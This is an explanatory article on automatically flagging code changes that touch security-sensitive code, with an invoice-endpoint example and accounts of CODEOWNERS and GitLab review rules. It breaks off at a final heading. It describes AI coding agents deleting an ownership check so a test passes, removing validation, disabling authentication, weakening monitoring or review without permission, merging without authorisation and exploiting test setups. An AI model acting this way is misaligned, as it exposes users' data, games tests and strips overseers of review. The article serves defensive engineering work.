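# Automatic flagging of code changes that touch security-sensitive code

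## What the checks look for, and why passing tests are not enough

Automatic flagging of security-sensitive code changes uses a program to examine every proposed change to a code base and pick out the ones that touch code on which security depends, such as login checks, permission rules, input validation and security logs. The hosting platform then holds those changes until a qualified person has reviewed them. Teams do this because they have many changes and few careful reviewers. The need has grown with AI coding agents, which use language models to edit files, run the tests and try again until the tests pass.

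### From diff to merge

When a team keeps its code on a platform such as GitHub, a developer or an agent works on a separate copy of the code and saves the work in steps called commits. When the work is ready, the author opens a pull request (called a merge request on some platforms), which is a proposal to merge the copy into the existing version, called the base branch. The platform computes the diff, the list of lines that the proposal adds and deletes.

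Automatic checks now build the program with the proposed change, run its test suite, and often add static analysis, in which another program examines the source code without running it. Each check passes or fails. Colleagues read the diff, usually while the checks run, and approve it or ask for changes. Somebody then merges the change.

By itself this is only a custom, and a hurried author can skip the reading. A merge gate, which is a rule the platform enforces, makes it a requirement by blocking the merge until stated conditions hold, such as all tests passing and someone from the security team approving.

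A flag is an automatic mark on a pull request that means a person needs to give it special review. It does not mean the change is wrong. Flags guard protections, which are code or configuration that enforces security: authentication checks (who is calling?), permission checks (may this caller do this?), validation checks (is the input well formed?) and security log records. A weakening change is one that stops a protection from holding somewhere it held before.

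Programs don't always recognise weakening changes correctly, so teams also define a security-sensitive region, which consists of the files, functions or settings whose changes must always get special review. Some flagged changes weaken nothing, and these are called false positives. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are weakening changes, and recall is the share of weakening changes that are flagged. Flagging every change would give perfect recall, but reviewers would still have to examine every change.

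### An invoice endpoint

An endpoint is an address at which a web application answers requests. This one, in Python, returns an invoice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<invoice_id>")
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    number = parse_invoice_id(invoice_id)
    invoice = db.get_invoice_or_404(number)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        abort(403)
    audit_log.write("invoice_read", user.id, number)
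    return jsonify(invoice)
```

The code contains four protections. `require_login` rejects anyone who has not logged in. `parse_invoice_id` accepts only a well-formed invoice number. The `if` statement compares the invoice's owner with the caller and, if they differ, returns 403, the web's standard code for "forbidden". The audit line records who read each invoice, information that investigators will want after a leak.

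Suppose the company now wants accountants to be able to read their clients' invoices. A developer writes a test for the new feature and hands the job to an agent:

```python
def test_accountant_reads_client_invoice():
    log_in("accountant")
    assert get("/invoices/1001").status_code == 200
```

Invoice 1001 belongs to a client, so the accountant gets a 403 and the test is red. The agent submits this diff:

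```diff
     invoice = db.get_invoice_or_404(number)
-    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
-        abort(403)
     audit_log.write("invoice_read", user.id, number)
```

The new test passes, and so do all the older ones, because customers can still read their own invoices. But anyone with a login can now read every invoice in the system by trying invoice numbers in order, starting from 1.

The right repair widens the condition to "the owner, or the owner's accountant". This version should be flagged too, because it lets in someone the old check kept out and is therefore a weakening change by the definition above. The weakening is deliberate, though, and a person who knows the company's rules can confirm it in a minute or two.

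### Why the tests stay green

With a thousand customers and one invoice each, there are a million possible pairs of caller and invoice. Leaving accountants aside, a thousand of those pairs should succeed and the other 999,000 should return a 403. A test suite that covers only permitted use draws all its cases from the thousand, where the endpoint gives the same answer with or without the ownership check, so more tests of this kind cannot detect that the check is missing. The accountant test makes matters worse because only the version of the code without the check passes it.

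*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, argues that because a test suite covers a finite set of behaviours, code can score highly on it while breaking invariants, the rules that must hold across every use of a program. The benchmark gives agents one set of tests to work against and holds another back. Strong and weak models alike came close to the maximum score on the visible tests and differed only on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but every model had one.

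A test and a protection sometimes conflict. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) studied agents that received explicit security requirements along with the task. On one benchmark, DualGauge, the code for 23 tasks became secure with these requirements, but for 17 of those tasks it then failed at least one functional test. In 7 of the 17, the code failed because it enforced a requirement the test did not expect. The quickest way to make such a test pass is to remove the enforcement.

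A test that logs in as a stranger, requests invoice 1001 and expects a 403 would have caught the diff above, and teams should write such tests. But they are only a partial defence. Someone has to think of each refusal in advance. Whoever opens a pull request can also edit the tests in the same diff, so *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of security review for pull requests, treats tests that a pull request adds or modifies as untrusted. A test can also pass because a different check refused the request. In one case from *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security flaws, an agent left a broken guard against the reuse of one-time tokens, but the expected error code still appeared because an unrelated version check rejected the request.

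The audit line is the worst case for testing. Deleting it changes no responses, so tests that check only responses still pass.

### Evidence that agents loosen safeguards

The invoice diff is invented, but coding agents do behave this way. Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and tools, tested as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Its *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports that the agents prioritised code that runs over code that is correct, and often ignored safety checks when there was an easier way to fulfil the user's request. Kapernikov's *The Reality Of Vibe Coding Ai Agents And The Security Debt Crisis* cites a Columbia researcher who saw agents remove validation checks, loosen database policies and disable authentication to make a runtime error go away. Neither account gives a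 rate, so they show that this happens but give little indication of how often.

The closest published measurement of how often fixing code breaks its security covers infrastructure code, the text files that describe a company's servers, storage and network permissions. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had language models write such files for 458 scenarios. After each attempt, they gave the model the errors from two validators, one of them a security scanner, and had it repair the file, up to five times. They looked for regressions, meaning security checks that passed before a repair and failed after it. At least one check regressed in 13.8% of the 5,968 recorded runs.

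Most of that figure is an artefact of counting. One check can apply to several resources, so if a file describes two storage buckets and one loses its encryption, the check both passes and fails. Agyekum and Santos defend a stricter figure of 3.3% of runs, which counts only checks that went from wholly passing to wholly failing. This is probably closer to a lower bound than a midpoint, since the strict count excludes real failures like the bucket that lost its encryption.

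Under the looser count, the researchers attributed 79.0% of regressions to restructuring, where the model rearranged whole blocks of the file, and only 3.6% to the plain deletion of a security setting. Their classifier tested for restructuring first, so some deletions will have been counted as restructuring. A two-line deletion like the one in the invoice diff may therefore be unusually easy to detect. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, date from 2024, and the study deliberately left out full agents, so 3.3% is a poor guide to what a current agent does in application code.

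More recent figures cover a related behaviour, agents working around the controls placed on them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to score 8,600 real coding sessions. In 1.9% of the sessions from the public part of the data, it found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Some agents merged pull requests into the main branch without authorisation, which is a good reason to have the platform enforce a gate rather than rely on an instruction to the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model circumvented restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The two rates are closer than they look, because the first is per session and the second is per completion, and a single session can contain many completions.

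How often models pass tests by exploiting the test setup instead of doing the work also changes between releases. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracked this rate on five suites of agent tasks. It generally rose from one model generation to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A team that bases its review policy on how this year's model behaves will have to keep revisiting it.

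### More changes than reviewers

A low rate still produces many incidents when the volume is high enough. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, an August 2026 post explaining why its service had failed, reports that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Merged pull requests had reached about 130 million a month, or roughly fifty every second, compared with a 2025 average of 43.2 million a month in GitHub's *Octoverse*. *Octoverse* also counts nearly a billion commits for the whole of 2025, which is so far below the 2026 monthly figures that the two must be measuring different things. The pull request figures may not be strictly comparable either, although GitHub's own chart shows the same steep rise. *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, by the newsletter writer basilsworkshop, relays an earlier update in which GitHub's chief technology officer attributed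 the growth to agentic development.

Human review has not kept pace with agents' code changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) analysed 26,999 pull requests, including many in which an agent changed both application code and the files that control deployment, a combination that one would want a second person to check. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' pull requests of this kind merged with no outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Those that were reviewed waited between about 16 and 50 hours. With delays that long, a busy team will let most changes through quickly, so it needs a way to choose the few that should wait for review.

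### Removed protections and missing ones

The deleted ownership check leaves a trace. The two lines are there in the diff with minus signs in front of them, and the base branch holds a working version to compare against. Now suppose that the agent's next task is to offer invoices as PDF files:

```diff
+@app.get("/invoices/<invoice_id>/pdf")
+def get_invoice_pdf(invoice_id):
+    user = require_login(request)
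+    number = parse_invoice_id(invoice_id)
+    invoice = db.get_invoice_or_404(number)
+    audit_log.write("invoice_pdf_read", user.id, number)
+    return render_pdf(invoice)
```

This diff causes the same harm, letting any customer read any invoice, because it adds an endpoint without an ownership check. It deletes nothing, and the original endpoint keeps its check. Existing protections therefore still hold, so this is not, strictly speaking, a weakening change.

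Chen and colleagues built their test cases around this difference. For 37 of them, they reversed a real security fix, so the diff shows the protection being removed. For another seven, they kept most of a real fix but left out one piece of enforcement, so a reviewer has to notice that something required is missing. They also describe a pull request from a production project that closely resembles the PDF endpoint. It accepted an identifier from the client and passed it to existing lookup code. The decisive evidence was in that unchanged code, which never checked that the identifier belonged to the current project.

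Agents leave such gaps even when the instructions state the requirement. One task in *SecProbe* required that only registered callers receive files, and said this check must be independent of the one that keeps requests inside the permitted folder. The agent restricted requests to the folder but still let a public guest access the files. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected agent code that met its verification criteria but failed the security purpose of the task. Two of its three main categories are omitted defences and incomplete ones. The third is new defects that the agent created, including 41 cases (24.1% of the total) in which the agent introduced a vulnerability that the original input did not have.

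Missing protections should be most common in new features, where the gap between how often code works and how often it is secure looks large. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 200 feature requests from real open-source projects, with separate tests for function and security. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays results from June 2026 in which the best combination of agent and model passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks and the security tests on 24.0%. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

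The two faults require different tools. A program can catch a removal by comparing the code before and after the change, using the old version as the standard. The PDF endpoint has no old version, so the program needs a rule such as "every endpoint that returns an invoice must check who owns it". Somebody who knows the application must write that rule before the pull request arrives.

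## Deciding which code counts as security-sensitive

A rule such as "every endpoint that returns an invoice must check who owns it" helps only if somebody has already decided that invoices need protection. Such decisions define the security-sensitive region of the code. This region is hard to define because the line of code that breaks a protection is often in a file that nobody associates with security.

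### The trusted computing base

The security-sensitive code in a system is all the code in its trusted computing base, the set of hardware and software components whose failure can break the security policy. The term dates from the early 1980s, when the US Department of Defense was writing standards for evaluating its systems. Components outside the base can have bugs, as long as those bugs can't give anyone more access than the policy allows.

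Suppose the policy is that only an invoice's owner and the owner's accountant may read it. The trusted computing base then includes the ownership check. It also includes `require_login`, since an attacker who can pass as the owner doesn't need to defeat the check. The session store, the database function that looks up an invoice by number, the web framework, the operating system and the pipeline that builds the program belong to the base too. Strictly, the base includes all the code in an ordinary web application, because that code runs in one process with one database password. Even a function that handles discount codes could read any invoice if somebody added a line to do it.

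No team can give special review to all the code that a broad definition of security-sensitive covers. Even a much narrower definition can cover a lot of changes. In two projects where researchers counted, about 60% of commits altered some privilege protection. In practice, a team guesses which parts of the codebase are most likely to fail, treats those as security-sensitive, and accepts the risk in the rest.

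The size of the base depends on the system's design, and security engineers try to keep it small enough to examine completely. Some processors can run part of a program in an isolated area that even the operating system cannot read. Gadey, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *GNN-Based Code Annotation Logic for Establishing Security Boundaries in C Code*, report that developers who can't tell which functions need this isolation often move the entire application into the isolated area, including its bugs.

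A web application can shrink its base by sending every read of an invoice through one function:

```python
def load_invoice_for(user, invoice_id):
    number = parse_invoice_id(invoice_id)
    invoice = db.get_invoice_or_404(number)
    if not may_read(user, invoice):
        abort(403)
    return invoice
```

If this function had existed, the PDF endpoint would have had an ownership check without its author thinking about it. For this one policy, the function reduces what needs the closest review to a few lines, the functions they call, and a rule that nothing else may call `db.get_invoice_or_404`.

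### Regions that people write down

The simplest way to define security-sensitive code is with a list of directories. Someone who knows the code lists paths such as `auth/` and `audit/`, and the tool flags every pull request that touches a file under them. The list is easy to write and read. It works well when security checks have their own directories, but some checks sit among other code. For example, an invoice endpoint might check who owns an invoice in the middle of a billing file. Adding the billing directory to the list would flag a change that deletes this check, but it would also flag every change to the invoice layout.

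Keyword searches can find security code in any folder. The Linux kernel project keeps a file listing whom contributors should notify about a change, and each entry can contain paths, search patterns for content, or both. The entry for seccomp, a feature that restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel, uses both. In the version shown in a documentation change by Kees Cook, the entry lists seccomp's own files and two identifiers, `secure_computing` and `TIF_SECCOMP`, to catch uses in other files.

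Keyword matching depends heavily on how much text the program searches. The Linux kernel's *get_maintainer* script used to search the whole of every affected file. According to a 2023 proposal on the kernel mailing list, correcting a single character in any file containing the word "clang" would therefore alert two maintainers and several mailing lists. A later change made the script search only the patch by default. This reduces unnecessary alerts, but a security team that copies the approach will miss a change to a line with no keyword in it, even if the rest of the file is full of them.

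Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, measured how accurately keywords identify security-related pull requests. They searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents for 33 words and phrases, then checked all 2,598 matches by hand. Of these, 1,293 (49.8%) were about security. Every match for "vulnerability", "encryption" or "CVE" (the prefix of public vulnerability identifiers) was correct, but only 13–37% of matches for "patch", "compliance" and "token" were. The keywords were more accurate on human-written pull requests from some of the same repositories, where 634 of 841 matches (75%) were about security.

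These percentages measure whether a change was about security, which is much easier to judge than whether it weakened something. They also come from prose, not code, although "token" is just as ambiguous in code, where it can mean a login credential or a fragment of text. Even the easier judgment is open to disagreement. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined a similar collection of more than 33,000 agent pull requests and found 675 that were security-related, about half as many.

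Imported library names are less ambiguous than other keywords because an import line gives the library's exact name. A team can treat every file that imports the encryption library or the session module as security-sensitive. However, a single import marks the whole file, and this method misses code that uses the library only through a wrapper.

Developers can also mark the code itself. Sourcegraph, a company that makes code search software, puts comments beginning "🚨 SECURITY:" on code that has had security problems or might cause them. According to Sourcegraph's *Continuous Review Process*, a monitor raises an alert when a change falls near one of these comments. The comment stays with the code when someone moves it, and developers can use it to explain why the code is there. A comment above the ownership check would have been enough to flag the agent's deletion. The program has to look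 for comments in both the base branch and the proposed version, or it may miss a diff that deletes both the check and its comment. Annotations don't help with the PDF endpoint, because nobody can annotate code that doesn't exist yet.

### Regions that a program works out

Call tracing defines the security-sensitive region as every function that can reach a sensitive operation, such as starting another program or reading an invoice. The team lists these operations. An analysis tool then builds a call graph, which records which functions call which, and traces backwards from each operation to find the functions in the region.

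The starting list is the weak point, because experts don't agree on what belongs in it. In *What's in a Package?*, Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) collected 14 published lists of sensitive functions in Java's standard library. Together the lists contained 3,866 functions, but only 16 appeared in more than three lists. The researchers built their own list of 227 functions, which cover access to files, the network and system processes. They drew on Java's documentation, the fixes for 255 known vulnerabilities and a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They also filtered the 16 functions down to 11, and their own list included 9 of these before a final adjustment.

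They then checked the list against functions known to be vulnerable. In 49.2% of the package versions they examined, the vulnerable function did not directly call anything on the list. Following longer chains of calls would catch more, but they did not measure how many more. They also did not estimate precision, because nobody has a complete list to compare with.

Call graphs can also include false connections and miss real ones. When several classes implement the same method, a common algorithm draws a connection to all of them, including classes the program never uses. When a program chooses a function by name while running, a technique called reflection, the graph has no connection. In the 1,210 packages that Rahman and colleagues analysed, the most common sensitive call was a reflection call that loads a class by its name, at 14.8% of the total.

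*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) proposes using a language model to extend the starting list for each project. The model uses names, comments and commit history to classify whether a function takes in untrusted data or does something dangerous with it. The paper's figures are inconsistent, so its design is more useful than its measurements.

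Another starting point is the code where past vulnerabilities were fixed. In the classic study, *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues traced each security advisory for Mozilla's browser code to its bug report, searched the version history for commits that mentioned the bug's number, and noted which files those commits changed. About 4% of components (424 of 10,452) had ever needed a security fix. Over roughly the next half-year, Mozilla made security fixes in 149 components, of which 81 had needed one before and 68 had not.

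The researchers concluded that past fixes predict future ones poorly, because 68 of the components that needed fixing had no earlier fix. Past fixes look more useful for deciding which code to treat as security-sensitive. A component with a past fix had about a 19% chance of needing another in that period, against roughly 0.7% for the rest. Reviewing the 4% of components with a past fix would have been a good use of reviewers' time, although it would have covered only 54% of those that needed fixing.

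Neuhaus and colleagues did better at finding vulnerable components with no record of past flaws by training a model on what each component imports and calls. Using imports, the model found 45% of the vulnerable components. Using function calls, 70% of the components it picked out were vulnerable. *Learning from What We Know* (2020) reports a later predictor with an average precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.84 on releases of Linux, OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark. That predictor was trained as if developers already knew every flaw in the earlier release. Real teams never have such complete labels, because they discover many flaws years late. Both methods also predict where programmers make mistakes, which is slightly different from identifying security-sensitive code, since a login module is security-sensitive even if no flaw has ever been found in it.

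The most ambitious approach trains a model to recognise sensitive functions directly. Gadey and colleagues' tool, CAL, turns C code into a graph whose nodes are small pieces of syntax, linked by the flow of control and data. A neural network scores every node. If it labels any node sensitive, CAL marks the line containing that node and the function containing that line. Recall rises from 86.05% for nodes to 96.23% for functions, but precision falls from 77.50% to 62.15%, so nearly four in ten of the functions CAL marks are not sensitive. The paper also gives a count of 1,133 sensitive functions found out of 1,237, which is a recall of about 92% rather than 96.23%.

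CAL defines sensitive code narrowly, as code that performs cryptography or handles data on its way to cryptographic code. It was trained only on programs that use the OpenSSL library, and labelling the examples took more than 1,100 hours. CAL also doesn't take a program's purpose into account. In a Bitcoin tool, it gave the lines that print a signature a 99% probability of being sensitive, although Bitcoin signatures are public. The invoice ownership check involves no cryptography, so a Python version of CAL would have no basis for marking it. A team that wanted a model to recognise permission checks would have to label its own examples.

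### How Sourcegraph and GitLab define it

Sourcegraph defines sensitive code by what it does. Its list of "sensitive interactions" contains operating system interfaces (files, running programs, network sockets), external services and cryptographic libraries. All of these involve calls to particular Go functions, so the security team can write a search for each. When a search finds something new in a pull request, the process calls for an automatic comment explaining how to use the function safely. Engineers who already know can ignore it. Another version of Sourcegraph's document adds static analysis and an AI assistant that grades the risk of each change to help the team decide which to review more thoroughly.

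The published list would not flag the invoice diff, because comparing an owner's number with a caller's number doesn't start a program, contact an outside service or encrypt anything. Lists like this are good at finding places where hostile input can do damage, but they are poor at finding missing permission checks because a permission check looks like any other `if` statement.

GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* identifies security-sensitive changes by what they do. It gives developers 16 reasons to call in the security team, including changing an existing security control, touching the permission model, handling user-supplied data, adding a database query, and adding or changing an API endpoint. Both invoice diffs meet several of these criteria, as does most work on any web application. A program could test only some of the criteria from a diff. It can detect a new endpoint,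 but somebody has to recognise that the code being changed is a security control.

A broad list of security-sensitive code is less of a burden for GitLab because the reviews it triggers don't block anything. The company calls them "guardrails instead of a gate". A team that wants to block merges until flagged code is reviewed will need a shorter list.

GitLab's *Security Review Framework*, a draft not yet rolled out, tries to identify the important cases with a score. Developers first answer yes-or-no questions, including whether a change indirectly affects authentication, authorisation or cryptography. The framework then adds up points. The PDF endpoint would get 4 for handling personal data, 4 for being open to every logged-in user, 2 for staying within the application's existing trust boundary and 3 for being a new feature. The total of 13 is "high risk" and requires a full review. The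 formula also gives up to 3 points for the size of the launch announcement. The draft lists past security issues as a factor worth up to 5 points, but the formula leaves them out.

### What people leave out

A team can find gaps in a region by going through the four kinds of protection one at a time, asking what code enforces each one and what could stop that code from running.

For authentication, the login code, password checks, tokens and sessions are plainly inside. Default settings are easier to miss. Raising the default life of a session from thirty minutes to thirty days changes one number in a settings file, and a stolen session then works for a month. The order of middleware, the functions that a framework runs on each request before the endpoint, matters as well. Suppose a company gateway logs people in and passes the user's name to the application in a request header:

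```diff
-app.use(drop_headers_not_from_gateway)
 app.use(load_user_from_header)
+app.use(drop_headers_not_from_gateway)
```

The application now reads the name before it discards forgeries, so anyone who can bypass the gateway can claim to be any user. The diff moves one line without changing its text.

Permissions code obviously includes ownership checks, role tables and database access policies, but people usually overlook caches. If a site stores each response under its web address to load pages faster, the cache keeps a copy of invoice 1001 the first time a customer opens it. The next person to request that address gets the copy, even if they shouldn't see the invoice, because the endpoint and its four protections never run.

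`parse_invoice_id` is obviously validation code, but it probably relies on a regular expression, which may be in a file of constants. GitLab's criteria are right to mention regular expressions. If the pattern is `^[0-9]+$`, deleting the final `$` makes the check accept any text that begins with a digit. `parse_invoice_id` rejects a bad number by raising an error, so an error handler that catches the error and continues with the raw text also disables the validation.

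Logging depends on more than the calls that write records. A filter that keeps one record in a hundred to save storage leaves the audit call unchanged, but if a thief copies 10,000 invoices, investigators will find only about 100 records. The logging library also needs attention. The Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 came from a feature of the Java library log4j that could load an object from an attacker's server. According to Rahman and colleagues, the feature was added in 2013 and was on by default, and most developers who used the library didn't know about it.

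Build files support all four kinds of protection because they determine which safeguards the finished program contains, which versions of outside libraries it uses and whether the security checks run. GitLab's criteria include any change to the scans in the build pipeline. Its *Application Security* page also lists separate tools that check for changed dependencies and for tampering with lockfiles, which record the exact library versions. The file that defines which code is security-sensitive should itself count as security-sensitive, because it also determines what gets checked.

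### Three definitions applied to the invoices

Suppose the invoice endpoints are in `billing/invoices.py`, and the team is choosing between three definitions:

- any file under `auth/` or `audit/`;
- any added or deleted line containing "login", "permission", "403" or "audit";
- any function that can reach `db.get_invoice_or_404`, found by call tracing.

The table gives the result for four harmful changes and two harmless ones.

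| Change | Directories | Keywords | Call tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the ownership check | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Add the PDF endpoint | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Accept expired sessions, in `auth/session.py` | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Cache responses by address, in `app/setup.py` | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fix a spelling mistake in `auth/session.py` (harmless) | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
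| Add a currency to the invoice data returned (harmless) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

The keywords match the PDF endpoint by luck, because the new code includes two protections, `require_login` and `audit_log`. An endpoint that sent invoices to anybody, with no login or audit record, would contain none of the four keywords and would get no flag.

Call tracing flags both invoice changes because both functions read invoices, which is a sound reason. It misses the expired sessions because it follows only the functions that lead to an invoice. Those functions call the session code as a guard, but it never reads an invoice. The tool could include everything the endpoints call, but that would add every formatting helper too.

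Using all three definitions together catches three of the four harmful changes, with two false positives. To catch the fourth, the cache change, someone has to check what runs before the endpoint and add `app/setup.py` to the list by hand.

### How the map goes stale

Path patterns that mark security-sensitive code can go out of date when files move. If a developer moves `auth/session.py` to `platform/identity/`, the pattern `auth/` no longer covers it. No error appears, because the pattern also matches no changed files when nobody has touched the login code. Coding agents may make this happen faster because they readily restructure code. Most of the regressions that Agyekum and Santos recorded under their looser count came from rearranged blocks.

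The definitions respond differently to changes in the code. Annotations move with the code. Call tracing recalculates the region on every run, but the list of operations it starts from goes out of date. If someone adds a second function that reads invoices, a trace from the first won't find the second one's callers. A region based on past fixes loses its link to any file that has since been renamed.

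The region can also include the right file but send its changes to the wrong people. In *MAINTAINERS*, Chancellor corrected an error of this kind in Linux. The kernel's script sent changes to `security/Kconfig.hardening`, a build file for hardening options, to the maintainers of the security subsystem, who had never handled a patch to it. Chancellor found the mistake by comparing the script's output with the names in the file's commit history, and any team can run the same comparison over its whole region.

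A program can do some of the other checking. It can list patterns that no longer match any file, and test both the old and new paths when a pull request moves a file, so that no file leaves the region unflagged. A team can also check the region against past security fixes. If it made 20 fixes last year and 7 changed only files outside the region, the region covers 65% of the team's known problems, and those 7 fixes show where to extend it. Sourcegraph's security team does something similar by turning patterns it discovers in code reviews into new monitors.

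A more direct test is to remove protections on purpose. On a scratch branch, someone deletes each of the invoice endpoint's four protections in turn and records whether a flag appears. The directory list flags none of the four deletions. The keyword list flags three, but it misses the change from `parse_invoice_id(invoice_id)` to plain `invoice_id` because that change contains none of its keywords, so it doesn't cover validation. Call tracing flags all four.

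Deliberately removing protections tests only the ones that somebody remembered. To look for others, a reviewer can read a random sample of the pull requests that got no flag. A sample of practical size gives only a rough upper limit on the miss rate. If 50 unflagged changes contain no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. But a single miss can reveal a whole kind of code that the security-sensitive region left out, such as the setup file that contains the cache.

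## Rules that tie file paths to required reviewers

Once a team has decided which files are sensitive, the simplest way to act on that is an ownership rule, which maps file paths to the people or teams who must review changes to them. The platform only compares paths, so these rules work equally for Python, database scripts and settings files. GitHub stores them in a text file called CODEOWNERS. It added the feature in 2017, and according to GitHub's *Introducing code owners*, the idea came from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

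### How GitHub evaluates the file

Each line of a CODEOWNERS file contains a path pattern followed by its owners, who can be individuals or teams. GitHub's *About code owners* describes how the platform uses the file when someone opens a pull request:

1. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then in the top folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. It reads the copy on the base branch, so if a pull request deletes the security team from the file, the old version still applies to that pull request.
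2. It compares each changed path with every pattern. `*` matches every file, `*.py` matches Python files in any folder, and `/auth/` matches everything inside that top-level folder.
3. If several patterns match a path, the last one in the file wins. The owners on the earlier lines have no say over that path.
4. GitHub requests a review from the winning owners. If the pull request is a draft, this doesn't happen until someone marks it as ready.
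5. GitHub blocks the merge only if an administrator has turned on a separate branch rule that requires approval from code owners. When a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

Without the branch rule, CODEOWNERS only requests a review from the security team. The author can merge before anyone on the team has read the change, unless another rule prevents it.

### A general rule that cancels a specific one

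Suppose the company with the invoice endpoint has this file, and has turned on the branch rule:

```
*                       @acme/developers
/auth/                  @acme/security
/billing/invoices.py    @acme/security
*.py                    @acme/python
```

Someone added the last line a year after the others so that Python specialists would see Python code. An agent then opens a pull request that makes `auth/session.py` accept expired sessions. The first, second and fourth lines all match that path. GitHub uses the last matching line, so it asks the Python team for a review and not the security team. One approval from the Python team satisfies the branch rule.

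Moving `*.py` up to the second line repairs the file:

| Changed file | Owner with `*.py` last | Owner with `*.py` second |
|---|---|---|
| `auth/session.py` | Python team | Security team |
| `billing/invoices.py` | Python team | Security team |
| `auth/README.md` | Security team | Security team |
| `web/invoice.css` | Developers | Developers |

The mistake is hard to notice because the security team still gets some review requests, such as those for the README in the login folder, but not those for the login code. Adding the security team to the last line wouldn't fix this, since either team could then approve a change alone, and the security team would get a request for every change to a Python file in the company.

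A pattern with no owner also cancels earlier lines for the files it matches. GitHub offers this as a way to exempt a subfolder, but if someone adds `/auth/` with no owner at the end of the file, any user with write access can approve changes to the login code.

GitHub's website shows each file's owner and the CODEOWNERS line that assigns it, so a person can check a few files by hand. For a whole repository, a short program can find the owner of every file in the security-sensitive region and fail if any file belongs to the wrong team. It should run whenever CODEOWNERS changes, because a new line can affect paths its author didn't consider.

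### Lines that GitHub skips

According to GitHub's current documentation, the platform skips any line with invalid syntax. An earlier matching line then determines who owns the files that the skipped line covered. If the `/auth/` line in the repaired file is invalid, the Python team owns the login code again. The branch rule is still on, and the pull request still shows an approval from a code owner, so the review requirement appears to be working. If no earlier line matches, the file has no owner and the branch rule doesn't require a code owner's approval for it.

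CODEOWNERS patterns are easy to get wrong because they look like the patterns in gitignore files, which list files Git should ignore. Two common gitignore features, `!` for exceptions and square brackets for character ranges, don't work in CODEOWNERS. Paths are also case-sensitive, so `/Auth/` doesn't cover `auth/`.

A line can stop working without anyone editing it. Owners need write access to the repository, and GitHub assigns no owner if a team doesn't exist or lacks that access. An administrator who changes permissions can therefore accidentally remove the security team from reviews of login code. GitHub also ignores the whole file if it reaches 3 MB, which is unlikely with hand-written rules but possible when a program generates a line for every file.

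GitHub highlights syntax errors on the CODEOWNERS file's page and lists them through its API. A team can add an automatic check that fetches this list and fails if it isn't empty. This is worth the small effort because an undetected error in the rules lets changes through without the required review.

### Required reviewers on GitHub and sections on GitLab

GitHub's required reviewer rule can enforce approval from both the security team and the Python team for the same file, which CODEOWNERS can't do. GitHub first released the rule in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026. An administrator creates it in a ruleset, a set of branch rules kept in the platform's settings instead of in a file, and can apply it to one repository or a whole organisation.

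According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a rule can name up to 15 teams. Each team has its own list of path patterns and its own number of required approvals, from 0 to 10. Setting the number to 0 adds the team to the pull request for information only. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* suggests requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files.

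Because each team has a separate list, a `*.py` pattern for the Python team has no effect on the security team's patterns. A change to `auth/session.py` needs approval from both. Order still matters within one team's list, because the rule supports exceptions:

```
auth/**
!auth/**/*.md
```

The second line exempts documentation in the login folder. If someone later added `!*.py` at the end, it would exempt the login code too. The rule accepts only teams as reviewers and is unavailable for repositories owned by an individual account. GitHub recommends keeping CODEOWNERS alongside it to record who owns which code and to request optional reviews.

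GitLab solves the same problem inside its own version of the CODEOWNERS file, which is part of its paid plans. GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* describes named sections, which the platform evaluates separately:

```
*                       @acme/developers

[Security][2]
/auth/                  @acme/security
/billing/invoices.py    @acme/security

[Python]
*.py                    @acme/python
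```

On GitLab, the last matching rule still applies, but only within its section. These same four rules, in the same order, removed the security team as a required reviewer on GitHub. On GitLab, they require a change to `auth/session.py` to have one approval from the developers, two from the security team (the number in brackets) and one from the Python team. An administrator must first turn on code owner approval for the branch. A `^` before a section's name makes its approvals optional in merge requests.

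GitLab's format doesn't support comments at the end of a line. GitLab treats any names in such a comment as owners, so `/auth/ @acme/security # ask @dana first` lets Dana approve changes to the login code. A later line in the same section can't reverse an exception written with `!`, even if that line is more specific.

GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* describes how GitLab handles errors in rules. If someone types `[Security` without the closing bracket, GitLab reads the heading as an ordinary rule and adds the lines below it to the section above, where they no longer need two approvals. If none of a rule's owners has access to the project, GitLab approves the rule automatically, because nobody could satisfy it. That keeps a typing error from blocking all work on a file, but it is the wrong choice for login code, where a security team would usually prefer a blocked merge.

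### Chromium's owners for messages between processes

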